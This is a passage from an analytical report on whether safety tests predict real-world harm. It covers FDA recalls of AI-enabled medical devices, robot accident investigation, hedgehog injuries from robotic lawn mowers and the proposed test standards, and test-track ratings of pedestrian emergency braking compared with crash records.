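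Researchers would need fewer robots in a study if they also counted less serious events, such as complaints or emergency stops. They would then have to show that robots with more of these events also cause more injuries. This may not be true of emergency stops, because a cautious robot that stops often might be safer than one that rarely stops.

### Evidence from medical devices

Researchers have been able to do something similar for medical devices that use AI because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes both its decisions on devices and its recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared devices to recalls. It used the FDA's summaries to sort the devices by the type of clinical validation the maker had reported: none, a test on existing patient data,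 or a trial that followed new patients.

Because all 950 devices had been cleared, Lee and colleagues compared the evidence behind each clearance. All certified robots have likewise passed their tests, so a robotics researcher could compare, for example, robots whose makers had tested them in real homes with robots tested only in laboratories.

Recalls affected 60 devices (6.3%), with 182 recall events in total. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for companies listed on a stock exchange as for others (2.4 to 14.6).

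The study does not prove that validation prevents failures. Makers that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways, and some makers may have done studies that the FDA's summaries leave out. A company that investigates complaints thoroughly might also recall more devices than a careless one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public validation reports, missed software fixes not labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. The analysis also didn't adjust for how much hospitals used each device, and people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used one.

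A later study found a less certain link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. The simple comparison looks much like the earlier result:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
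| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Ren and colleagues then modelled the time from authorisation to recall, accounting for more than 30 characteristics. Devices with missing information had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with a reported study. The 95% credible interval, which under the model has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so it includes 1, meaning no difference. The method also shrinks weak associations towards no effect, to avoid treating chance patterns as real, so the estimate may be too low.

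Devices that combined software with hardware had 4.45 times the recall rate of software-only devices (1.92 to 10.66). Robots also combine the two, so a study of robots would have to separate machinery failures from controller failures. The most common type of problem reported for recalled devices was in how people used them. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when people use a device in a setting other than the original one.

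### Accident investigation and event recorders

Investigators can learn a lot from a single accident with good enough data. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues propose investigating accidents with robots that work among people as rigorously as air and rail accidents. The investigators would establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Their work would be separate from any attempt to assign blame, so that witnesses and companies could speak openly.

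Accident investigators would rely on what Winfield and colleagues call an "ethical black box", which continuously records what a robot senses and does. For a talking robot with arms, it would store samples of camera images and sound, motor commands, joint positions, speech, battery level, internet connection and location. It would also record the robot's high-level decisions. The record of decisions matters most for a learned controller, because investigators could not tell from its code why the robot turned left.

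Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented accident. An elderly woman called Rose falls off a chair in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to call for help. The recorder's data show that the robot had been losing its connection to the hub linking it to sensors around the flat, and that its own sensors were producing errors. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. A cleaner says she wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, as the retirement complex required, and the investigators conclude that this had almost certainly damaged its sensors.

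The investigators then draw a diagram of causes, checking each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed in one of its main safety tasks. They recommend adding a backup connection and stopping the disinfecting, among other changes. A laboratory could use the same findings to improve its tests, for example by wiping a robot's sensors with disinfectant a hundred times, disconnecting the Wi-Fi and then checking whether the robot still detects a fall.

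Winfield and colleagues want the team investigating a robot accident to include an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the accident site, and an engineer from the manufacturer. When they wrote, no agency existed to assemble such a team for these robots. They propose that existing health and workplace regulators set up robot accident branches, and that somebody start recording all such accidents, including near misses.

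The Tallinn accident shows why investigations should be independent. The transport company said the robot had left the scene and suggested that this might be an offence. Starship said its data showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. The police had to find out what happened, and Starship held important evidence in a dispute about its own conduct. An independent investigator with access to the original recording could check Starship's account.

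Recorders would also bring cameras and microphones into people's homes, or at least keep more of what a robot's existing ones pick up. Overwriting old data limits the intrusion. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and some car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds. A recorder that keeps only the last day can help explain an accident, but it cannot show how long the robot had run without one. A manufacturer could also keep a permanent count of operating hours and protective stops under each software version. The count would need almost no storage and would give researchers the exposure data they lack, without keeping any images or sound.

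## Robotic lawn mowers and hedgehogs

Researchers have laboratory results for named models of robotic lawn mower and records of many injuries to European hedgehogs in gardens. These small nocturnal animals are declining in several western European countries. The mowers went on sale under a safety standard, but its tests deal with harm to people.

### What the mower standard tests

*Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), from the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), sets out EN 50636-2-107, the European standard for battery-powered robotic mowers. The Czech database nlfnorm.cz, in its entry *EN 50636-2-107:2015*, lists the standard as harmonised under EU machinery law, so mowers built to it are presumed safe.

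Several requirements keep people's hands and feet away from the blades. Under CENELEC's 2021 amendment, the blades must stop within two seconds of a sensor detecting that somebody has lifted or tilted the mower. A tester also pushes an artificial foot towards the blades from all round the machine, with a force of up to 20 newtons (roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water), and the foot must not reach the path of the blades. CENELEC's 2018 amendment added a test with a standing child's foot, and *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A2:2020* (CENELEC, 2020) added one with a kneeling child's foot. The UK committee voted against the standard. BSI (2018), the British standards body, recorded the committee's concern that the 60° angle at which the lift sensor operates is excessive.

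The mower must also have an obstruction sensor, which the 2015 text defines as a device that senses contact with an obstruction. When the sensor triggers, the wheels must stop driving in that direction within *t* = *D*/*v*, where *D* is the distance from the mower's front edge to the nearest point the blades reach, and *v* is the mower's speed. A mower with 15 cm of clearance that travels at 0.5 m/s has 0.3 seconds to do this. The mower therefore stops before its blades reach the obstacle, if the obstacle triggers the sensor as soon as the front edge touches it.

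An adult's ankle will usually trigger a robotic mower's bumper, but a young hedgehog may not. The 2021 amendment limits the force of a collision to 260 newtons for the first half-second and 130 newtons after that. A bumper that needs 20 newtons to trigger would be well within those limits. But a 400-gram hedgehog weighs about 4 newtons, so a mower might push it across the grass with a force of only a few newtons and never trigger the bumper.

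A manufacturer may add a non-contact sensor that slows the mower before it hits something. If the mower relies on this sensor to meet the force limits, the sensor must respond to a rigid upright cylinder 70 mm across and 400 mm tall. A young hedgehog is only about 70 mm tall, so a sensor aimed too high to detect it could still detect the cylinder every time.

The standard's stated scope covers all significant hazards of these mowers, in intended use and foreseeable misuse. However, it excludes environmental hazards other than noise, and the standard has no hedgehog test.

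### Collisions with dead hedgehogs

Sophie Lund Rasmussen, a hedgehog biologist, led an early set of collision tests, described in the British Hedgehog Preservation Society's *New research*. Each of 18 mower models ran into dead hedgehogs 12 times, with the animals drawn from four weight classes and placed in three positions. Some models badly mutilated the carcasses, while others consistently did no damage. None of the mowers detected a hedgehog before touching it, and none detected the smallest animals, those under 200 grams, at all. If all 18 models met the same European safety rules, as they presumably had to, compliance did not predict which were safer for hedgehogs.

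Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues then tested 19 models (*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, 2023). They used hedgehogs that had died at Danish rescue centres, mostly from infections. They chose animals weighing 250 to 600 grams, like juveniles that have recently left their mothers, because this weight class had given the most varied results in the earlier tests.

The testers placed each hedgehog on a coconut mat, the surface that the mower standard recommends for its safety tests. They usually started the mower 3 metres away so that its blades would be at full speed when it reached the hedgehog, and they restarted any run in which the mower veered off course. They normally tested each model on one hedgehog in six positions: two lying on its side, two standing in line with the mower and two standing at an angle to it.

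Rasmussen and colleagues scored each run from 0, if the mower turned away without contact, to 4, if it injured the hedgehog. Scores of 1 to 3 covered contact without injury. Only one run scored 0. When the testers repeated it, the mower hit the hedgehog and scored 3. They suspect that in the first run, the mower had detected something larger in the background, such as the camera filming the test.

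The hedgehog's height predicted injury better than its weight or circumference did. The risk rose with height up to about 7 cm and then fell. A plausible reason for the fall is that a taller animal meets the front of the housing and triggers the sensor, while a shorter one slips under the edge. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the data included only eight different heights.

Testing on a mat instead of grass might make the results less relevant to gardens. Rasmussen and colleagues compared their results with the earlier ones from lawns and found no evidence of a difference. But by their estimate, the odds of injury in the later tests could have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 2 times those in the earlier ones. The two sets of tests also used different carcasses. The mat may well be a good substitute, but these data can't rule out a difference large enough to matter.

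The earlier study linked pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive to less harm, but the later analysis found no clear effect of any design feature. Only two of the 19 models in the later analysis had fixed blades, so it provides little evidence about blade type. For now, a buyer can't judge a mower's safety for hedgehogs from its specification sheet.

Husqvarna and STIHL helped fund the later study. They were also the only makers to supply mowers when the researchers asked, and 17 of the models were tested at Husqvarna's headquarters. Rasmussen and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the design, analysis or interpretation. Four models caused no injuries or extremely few, and three of those came from STIHL, Husqvarna and Gardena, a Husqvarna brand. However, other Husqvarna models injured carcasses, which a study designed to favour its sponsor would probably not have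 reported. Repeating the tests at an independent laboratory could settle whether the makers' involvement affected the results.

### A proposed hedgehog test

Rasmussen and colleagues used these results to design a standard test, which they want CENELEC to adopt. The test replaces carcasses with two dummies. One represents a juvenile under 400 grams and 7 cm tall, and the other an adult over 600 grams and at least 10 cm tall. The mower runs at each dummy 60 times on the coconut mat, 20 times in each of three standing positions. A model fails if it causes a single injury. To earn a label as safe for hedgehogs, it must score 2 or lower in every run. A model that scores 3 but never 4 does not fail, but it gets no label.

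The positions come partly from an experiment with live animals. Leibniz-IZW's *Hedgehogs being injured by robotic lawn mowers* (2024), a press release from a wildlife research institute in Berlin, says that researchers showed 50 hedgehogs a mower with its blades removed and never let it touch them. The animals tended to run away or stand in one of the three positions. The most common posture, upright with the snout tucked inwards, occurred in 43% of cases, but the testers could not reproduce it with a carcass because the head would not stay in place. The proposed test also leaves out hedgehogs curled up on their sides, because a rigid dummy cannot easily imitate them.

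Under the 3/*n* rule, 60 runs without an injury are consistent with an injury rate of up to about 5% per collision. If 110,000 mowers each ran into one young hedgehog a year, a 5% rate would mean 5,500 injuries and a 1% rate would mean 1,100. A model with a true rate of 1% would have a 55% chance of completing its 60 runs with the small dummy without an injury.

The bound is still a large improvement on the existing results. Rasmussen and colleagues tested each model about ten times. Ten runs without an injury are consistent with an injury rate of up to 26%, so the models that did no harm in the study may not all be equally safe.

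The researchers chose the number of runs by simulating results for 25 to 150 runs per model, using the injury rates of 15 models. Precision improved much less after about 50 runs. They had to leave out the four models with few or no injuries, which are the most likely to earn a label, because their method could not estimate a rate for them. A laboratory would need far more than 60 runs to distinguish a mower that injures one hedgehog in 100 from one that injures one in 1,000.

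The bound also applies only to collisions like those in the test. In a garden, a mower may reach a hedgehog while turning, hit it off-centre, or push it against a fence.

### The injury record in Germany

Anne Berger, a biologist at Leibniz-IZW who also worked on the proposed test, collected cases from people who treat injured hedgehogs. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) describes 370 animals with cuts, reported through a private Facebook group between June 2022 and October 2023. Each report had to include photographs, a date and place, and the name of whoever had treated the animal.

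Of the 370 hedgehogs, 60 died in care, 115 were so badly hurt that their carers had them put down, and 120 survived. The fate of the other 75 was unknown or still undecided. At least 47% therefore died. Among the 295 with a known outcome, 59% died.

The records do not identify the tool that caused each injury or give the model of any mower. Any of the injuries could have come from a string trimmer, a scythe or a robotic mower. Accounts of the study often leave out this uncertainty. *47 % der verletzten Igel sterben*, an article on the consumer website SmartHome Kompass, attributes all 370 injuries to robotic mowers.

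The number 370 can't be turned into an injury rate either. Berger notes that Germany has no reliable estimate of its hedgehog population. A rate per mower would require the number of mowers in the areas covered and the hours they ran at night. The reports also came from only 71 people or centres, and many large rescue centres were too busy to take part. Some cases were years old when reported, the earliest from 2013, so the 370 cases did not all occur during the 16 months of collection.

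Berger found more cases in July to October 2023 than in the same months of 2022, and concludes that cuts are becoming more common. That may be true, since mower sales were rising, but the Facebook group was just starting in July 2022, and more people may have known about it a year later.

### Do the weekdays point to mowers?

There was no record of which tool caused the injuries, so Berger looked at which days people found the animals. German noise rules forbid most powered garden tools on Sundays and at night, but robotic mowers are quiet enough to run at any time. If other tools caused most of the cuts, there should be fewer fresh injuries on Sundays.

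Berger separated hedgehogs found within about 12 hours of injury from those with older wounds. The number found did not vary significantly by day of the week in either group (chi-square test, *p* = 0.27 for fresh wounds and 0.89 for older ones). In the 2024 press release, Berger calls this lack of a weekly pattern "a clear indication" that robotic mowers are often the cause of the injuries.

The paper itself is more cautious. Berger writes in the introduction that an above-average number of cases on Sundays would point to robotic mowers. Fresh cases were somewhat more common on Tuesdays, Saturdays and Sundays, but Berger acknowledges that this could be chance, and argues instead that the number of cases on Sundays was not below average.

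With only 121 fresh cases in the study, the chi-square test could easily have missed a real drop in injuries on Sundays. Suppose that half of the injuries came from tools that nobody used on Sundays and half from mowers that ran equally every day. Sundays would then account for about 7% of injuries, compared with 14% under an even spread, and the test would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference.

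People also spend more time in their gardens at weekends. If they were twice as likely to find an injured hedgehog on a Sunday as on another day, that would almost exactly offset the dip in this example. Berger raises the same possibility for older wounds, which people found somewhat more often from Saturday to Monday.

The age of the wounds is also uncertain. Berger classed a wound as fresh if somebody saw the accident or if the photographs and report showed no maggots or dead tissue. A two-day-old cut that flies had not reached could therefore count as fresh, which would make any difference between weekdays harder to detect.

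Even so, the weekday data slightly support mowers as the cause, because the fresh cases show no sign of a dip on Sundays. The collision tests are stronger evidence that mowers can cause such injuries. Together, the data and the tests make it likely that mowers caused some of the 370 cases, but they don't show whether the share was 20% or 80%. Rescue centres could narrow this down by asking the people who found the hedgehogs which machines had been running nearby.

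### A city with no reports

Karlsruhe, in south-west Germany, considered banning night mowing but decided not to pursue a ban for now. Stadt Karlsruhe's *Sachstand Allgemeinverfügung zum Schutz von Igeln und anderen nachtaktiven Kleintieren vor Mährobotern* (2026), a briefing for councillors, says that the city had received no complaints about mowers running at night and no reports of mowers injuring or killing hedgehogs.

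Karlsruhe's figure of zero seems hard to reconcile with those from Leipzig. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer et al., 2026), a motion by the Green group in the German parliament, cites about 400 injured hedgehogs and up to 40 dead ones in Leipzig in 2024. The actual difference between the two cities may be smaller, because somebody who finds a bleeding hedgehog is likely to take it to a vet or a rescue centre and may never think of telling the city council. Karlsruhe's zero might therefore be due to the lack of an obvious place to report injuries.

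The city also cannot use its count of zero injuries to set an upper bound on the injury rate, because it does not know how many times a mower met a hedgehog or what share of any injuries its officials would have heard about.

Karlsruhe also asked Cologne about its night ban, which took effect in October 2024, and learned that nobody had reported a breach. The owners may all have complied, or breaches may have gone unnoticed because the mowers are designed to be quiet and few neighbours check for them at night.

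### Realistic dummies and camera mowers

The mowers in the published carcass tests relied on touch, and none of the 19 models that Rasmussen and colleagues tested had camera vision. Newer mowers use cameras, lasers or both. SmartHome Kompass reports that the manufacturer eufy showed a mower with thermal-image detection at a Berlin electronics show in 2026.

Ebner and colleagues say that none of the five models in a 2025 German test reliably avoided hedgehogs. They add that more recent tests show substantial progress, especially in mowers that combine cameras with laser sensors. They give no detection rates for these newer mowers, so it is unclear how reliably the mowers avoid hedgehogs.

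The mower standard is also changing to accommodate such sensors. CENELEC's *Sicherheit elektrischer Geräte für den Hausgebrauch und ähnliche Zwecke* (2026) is a draft amendment that went to a final vote in January 2026. It defines an obstruction sensor as one that detects a person or obstruction with or without contact.

Testing a mower that detects hedgehogs by camera requires a more realistic dummy than testing one that relies on a bumper. A bumper responds mainly to height, weight and stiffness, so it hardly matters in a bumper test that the dummy Rasmussen and colleagues were developing has no head and looks the same from front and back. A camera detector is usually software trained on images, and it might depend on the face, the spines or the outline.

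Leibniz-IZW has been working on another dummy with the crash-test company CTS and the computer magazine *c't*. Leibniz-IZW's *Crash tests, emergency brake assistants and night bans* (2025) says that the team wants one that works with bumpers, ultrasound, lasers, cameras and thermal imaging. *Biofidelic hedgehog*, the manufacturer's product page, offers it in six versions, including a curled-up one. The test objects differ considerably:

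| Test object | Size | Appearance and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder in the mower standard | 70 mm across, 400 mm tall | Colour matches the background; same temperature as the air |
| Dummies in the proposed hedgehog test | 7 cm tall and at least 10 cm tall | No head; front and back alike |
| Leibniz-IZW and CTS dummy | 180 g to 1,800 g | Fur and spines; optional heating to 35 °C |

In October 2024 the Leibniz-IZW team forced mowers to run over prototype dummies and hedgehog carcasses. The injuries looked very similar, but the dummies were still slightly too heavy and inflexible. A dummy that is too heavy could make a mower seem safer than it is, because the dummy resists being pushed and so triggers the bumper sooner. Stiffness might matter too. Rasmussen and colleagues found no significant difference between frozen and thawed carcasses, but they had only 12 frozen ones, and their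 estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

Similar injuries show that the dummy is a good substitute once the mower has hit it, but not that a camera would detect the dummy and a live hedgehog equally well. A detector trained on photographs of real hedgehogs may miss the dummy, and a mower that would have avoided live animals would then fail the test. The opposite error, passing a mower that would hit live hedgehogs, is more dangerous. heise online's *Crash test* describes a plan to let manufacturers buy the same dummies that magazines use to test mowers. This works well for bumpers, but a manufacturer could also add pictures of the dummy to its training data. Its mower might then detect the dummy every time and miss a wet hedgehog half-hidden by leaves.

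The test surroundings can also affect the result. Rasmussen and colleagues ran all their tests in daylight, and their protocol places the dummy on a bare mat, whereas most hedgehogs cross lawns in the dark. The one time a mower avoided contact, it may have been responding to the filming equipment. Detection by a thermal camera depends on the temperature of the surroundings, because a warm dummy stands out more on a cold night than on a lawn that has been in the sun all day.

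Sixty runs in one scene would have the same weakness as fifty grasps of one cup, especially when testing a camera. In a bumper test, the dummy tips or slides a little differently each time, but a camera may receive almost the same image on every approach. Varying the light, grass, weather and the dummy's posture would be more informative, although failures would be harder to reproduce.

Researchers could check whether the dummy is a fair test by running several camera mowers, with their blades removed, towards dummies and live hedgehogs in the same gardens at night. They would compare how often and from how far away each mower detected each target. If the mowers that did best with the dummies also did best with the animals, the dummy would at least be suitable for ranking products. The experiment with 50 live hedgehogs shows that such a study is feasible. Carcasses would be a poor substitute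 for live hedgehogs in tests of thermal cameras, since they are cold unless heated. Researchers who test automatic braking in cars have a similar problem with pedestrian dummies and reflective clothing.

### Certification or a night ban

Ebner and colleagues want Germany to require mowers to be certified as safe for hedgehogs by 2030, preferably through a change to EN 50636-2-107. The test they propose would cover hedgehogs of all ages and different kinds of terrain. In the meantime, they want a national law restricting mowers to daylight. From 2027, new mowers would have software that prevents them from running at night whatever the owner's settings, with exceptions for sports clubs.

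A night ban has an advantage over certification because it does not depend on how well a test predicts a mower's behaviour in the field. It reduces encounters between hedgehogs and mowers, including mowers that people already own. But it would not protect every hedgehog, because some are active by day or hide at the edge of a lawn.

In June 2026 the parliament's environment committee recommended rejecting the motion. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2026) records the arguments. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) said that there was little reliable data, that enforcement would create bureaucracy, and that wildlife-friendly gardens would do more good. They added that cars had not been banned even though road traffic had killed half a million hedgehogs. The Social Democrats doubted that it was a federal responsibility and said that, as far as they knew, mowers made in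 Germany already had hedgehog protection. The Greens replied that towns had asked for a national rule because making their own was so much work. They also argued that certification would help European manufacturers compete with cheap imports that cannot detect hedgehogs.

The Christian Democrats are right that data are lacking, at least on how many hedgehogs mowers injure. But the collision tests show that some models cut small hedgehogs while others rarely or never do, and a government could reasonably want buyers to know which models do so without first establishing a national injury rate. The claim about German mowers is weaker, since neither the committee's report nor the motion provides test results to support it.

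The German cities of Cologne, Leipzig, Mainz, Göttingen and Munich have restricted night mowing on their own initiative, and ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026) reports that the district of Kassel did so in July 2026. In Switzerland, the government of the canton of Bern opposed a night ban in November 2026 and preferred public information and more natural gardens, according to Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026). The cantonal parliament makes the final decision. PUBLICUS's *Das Aus für Rasenmähroboter* (2026), a German legal article, argues that existing law already forbids robotic mowing by day as well as by night.

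### Comparing test results with gardens

Unlike most certification, the collision tests produced different results for different products, so researchers could check whether the mower models that injured the most carcasses also injure the most hedgehogs in use. Neither Rasmussen and colleagues nor Berger made this comparison, and Berger's reports could not be used for it because they do not include the mower models.

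Adding a field for the mower model would be of limited help, because the person who finds an injured hedgehog may not know which mower was responsible. At least 60% of the hedgehogs in Berger's study had wounds more than 12 hours old, and by then an animal might have left the garden where the accident happened.

Researchers might do better to start with the mowers. They could recruit owners of several models with different test results and install wildlife cameras in their gardens. The footage would show how often each mower encountered a hedgehog, how often it hit one and whether the hedgehog was hurt, so researchers could calculate the number of injuries per encounter. To avoid harming animals, they could remove the blades and count the contacts that would probably have caused a cut, but they would then have to rely on the collision tests to judge which contacts those were.

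The local bans offer another way to find out how many injuries mowers cause. Rescue centres in and around Cologne could compare the share of hedgehogs arriving with cuts before and after October 2024, and researchers could compare that change with the change in similar cities without a ban. If mowers running at night cause most of the cuts, the share should fall in Cologne relative to the other cities. If it doesn't, either other tools are responsible or owners are ignoring the ban. Manufacturers of internet-connected mowers could help distinguish these explanations by publishing how many hours their mowers run at night in each city.

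## Automatic braking for pedestrians: test-track ratings against crash records

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when the driver does not react in time. Since 2019, a US research body has tested and rated how well the system works for pedestrians. Researchers can check what those ratings predict about real crashes because millions of cars have the system, police report the crashes, and insurance records show how many cars were on the road. Studies of robotic mowers and care robots lack such records.

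### How the car decides to brake

Most systems use a camera, often backed up by radar, and software trained on images typically detects the people in the camera's view. *Pedestrian Detection Using Multispectral Images and a Deep Neural Network* describes one such detector. A simpler rule can then determine when to brake. The car divides its distance from the pedestrian by its speed to get the time to collision, warns the driver when that time becomes short, and brakes when it becomes shorter still. *Research on Longitudinal Active Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Emergency Braking Pedestrian System* tests such a rule in simulation.

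Night tests in the American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) show how little time automatic braking has to prevent a collision. A Toyota Camry travelling at 40 km/h warned its driver about 22 m from a dummy and braked at about 13 m. A car at that speed needs 6.3 m to stop even if it brakes at 1 g, about as hard as the cars in these tests did. A Honda Accord that began braking at 5.9 m hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h.

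### The track test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, runs the best-known US test. Its *Front crash prevention* describes the current version. In the two crossing scenarios, a platform carries a pedestrian dummy across the car's path while a motor moves the dummy's legs to imitate walking.

| Scenario | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
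| Child runs out from behind parked vehicles | 19 and 40 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult walks across the road | 19 and 40 km/h | Dark |
| Adult stands near the edge of the lane, facing away | 40 and 60 km/h | Dark |

The car makes three runs at each speed and earns points for how much it slows on average. At 60 km/h it also earns points for warning the driver at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The crossing scenarios count for more because they represent the most common pedestrian crashes. At night, testers test the car with both low and high beams.

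The original rating used only daylight runs, with grades from "superior" down to "no credit". IIHS limited its safety awards to models with pedestrian detection and credits this with spreading the technology, according to SlashGear's *Tougher auto-braking test may send automakers back to the drawing board*. In *The Pedestrian Problem*, Aylor (2022) shows that the share of superior ratings rose from 21% in 2019 to 54% in 2022, while the share of models with no system available fell from 44% to 12%.

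### What the crash records showed in 2022

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars with and without the system among models that offered it as an option. Comparing cars of the same model removes most differences in size and shape, although buyers who pay for a safety feature may also drive more carefully. The cars were from model years 2017 to 2020. The study covered about 1,500 police-reported crashes, according to Digital Insurance's *Pedestrian crash avoidance tech works but not in the dark, IIHS*.

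Cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 25–27% fewer pedestrian crashes, depending on the method, and 29–30% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. But Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning.

A small benefit in the dark without street lighting could have gone unnoticed. About 14% of US pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened in those conditions, and the same share of 1,500 crashes would be 210. If half of those involved cars with the system, and both groups of cars drove equally far, a result of no difference would be compatible with anything from a 24% reduction to a 31% increase. A 15% reduction would be within that range, but a benefit as large as the 32% reduction in daylight would be unlikely.

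The daylight test could not have revealed any of these gaps because it had no runs in the dark, none above 60 km/h, and none with the car turning. CHOP's *Re-evaluating Automatic Emergency Braking* similarly reports room for improvement in situations that the safety tests left out. However, the system reduced crashes by 33% on lit streets at night, which the daylight test also left out. Somebody reading the test procedure could have listed the missing conditions without knowing which ones would matter.

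The system's benefit also depends on the conditions in which crashes happen. About 36% of fatal US pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened in the dark without street lighting. If the system prevented none of the crashes in those conditions and 32% of the rest, it would prevent about 28% of all pedestrian crashes but only about 20% of the fatal ones.

### The night test

A 2019 track test by AAA predicted the kind of failure that Cicchino later found in the crash records. AAA drove four cars at an adult dummy at night, on low beams and without street lighting. None of them braked or gave a warning in any of 16 runs.

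IIHS announced plans for a night test alongside the crash study, in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). It published the first ratings that August in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), and only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top grade. Twelve got one of the two lowest grades, and eight of those had done well in daylight, so the daylight rating predicted performance at night poorly. Since 2024, IIHS has run the adult scenarios only in the dark for cars that rely on cameras, and has combined the results into a single rating.

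In *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,894 of the institute's track trials, covering 212 vehicles. On average, the systems responded later and slowed the car less at night with low beams than by day or with high beams.

When AAA repeated its night test in 2025 with newer versions of the same four models, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs. The Camry succeeded in all five of its runs, the Tesla Model 3 in four, the Accord in two and the Chevrolet Malibu in one. IIHS's night rating may have encouraged these improvements, but sensors were getting better anyway.

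### Dummies in reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at a pedestrian dummy at 40 km/h under three levels of street lighting. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips help human drivers recognise a walking person's movement.

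The Honda CR-V never slowed for the jacket or the strips, even under street lighting in which it slowed for plain black clothing. The Mazda CX-5 never slowed for the strips either, but on an unlit road it reduced its speed by 53% for the jacket, compared with 30% for black clothes alone. The Subaru Forester stopped in every trial but one. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the dummy look like separate pieces instead of a person.

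A high night rating did not rule out this failure. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists the Forester's night rating as superior and the CR-V's as advanced, the second-highest. The CX-5 had no IIHS night rating.

The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 trials, but that figure doesn't estimate how often they would hit people. Kidd and Spivey chose only three models, ran each combination at most three times, and stopped early if a car repeatedly failed to respond. They also didn't test strips on the fluorescent clothing that road workers wear.

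AAA tested cars with a dummy wearing a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. In daylight, the clothing did not worsen the cars' performance. At night, the Accord reacted to the dummy in three of five runs with ordinary clothes and in none of five with high-visibility clothes. This difference could be due to chance, since three reactions spread randomly over the ten runs would all fall in the ordinary-clothes runs about 8% of the time. The Malibu avoided the dummy three times with the high-visibility clothes and once without them, and the Camry avoided it every time in either outfit.

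This problem would be hard to discover from crash records, because police reports contain little about how visible a pedestrian was. A researcher might never learn that the victims were wearing reflective strips. Track tests were better suited to finding the problem, once researchers thought to change the dummy's clothes. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations vary the clothing, because a standard dummy may encourage manufacturers to design detectors too narrowly. A standard hedgehog dummy might have the same effect on the design of camera mowers.

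### Newer estimates from Sweden and the United States

Cicchino's figures describe cars that are now six to nine years old. Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, studied Swedish crashes from 2012 to 2022. They did not know how far the cars had driven, so they estimated each group's exposure from the number of times another vehicle had hit its cars from behind, because pedestrian detection should not affect those crashes.

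Cars with the system hit 438 pedestrians and were hit from behind 1,361 times, a ratio of 0.322. Cars without it hit 1,690 pedestrians and were hit from behind 4,206 times, a ratio of 0.402. The first ratio is 19.9% lower, which is the estimated reduction in pedestrian crashes. The method would exaggerate the benefit if cars that brake automatically were more likely to be hit from behind.

The largest recent US study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), uses the same method. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, combined equipment data for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It counted collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars. The partnership's previous study, MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, found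 a 9% reduction.

| Study and type of crash | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues, all pedestrian crashes | 19.9% | 10.2% to 29.6% |
| Same study, daylight | 20.3% | 8.3% to 32.3% |
| Same study, darkness | 16.9% | −1.0% to 34.8% |
| PARTS, all injury crashes | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| Same study, fatal or serious injury | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |

The studies' estimates of the benefit range from 8.5% to Cicchino's 27%. PARTS included cyclists, whom some of the systems may not have been designed to detect. It also compared cars of different models, while Cicchino compared cars of the same model. Neither PARTS nor the Swedish study had data on whether the system was switched on at the time of the crash.

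It is also unclear whether newer cars have overcome the problem with unlit roads. Amin and colleagues think better sensors may explain the apparent benefit in darkness, but their interval for that benefit includes zero. Their figures also combine lit and unlit roads, so a benefit only on lit roads could produce the same result. PARTS found no difference by lighting, but says it may have had too few crashes to detect one.

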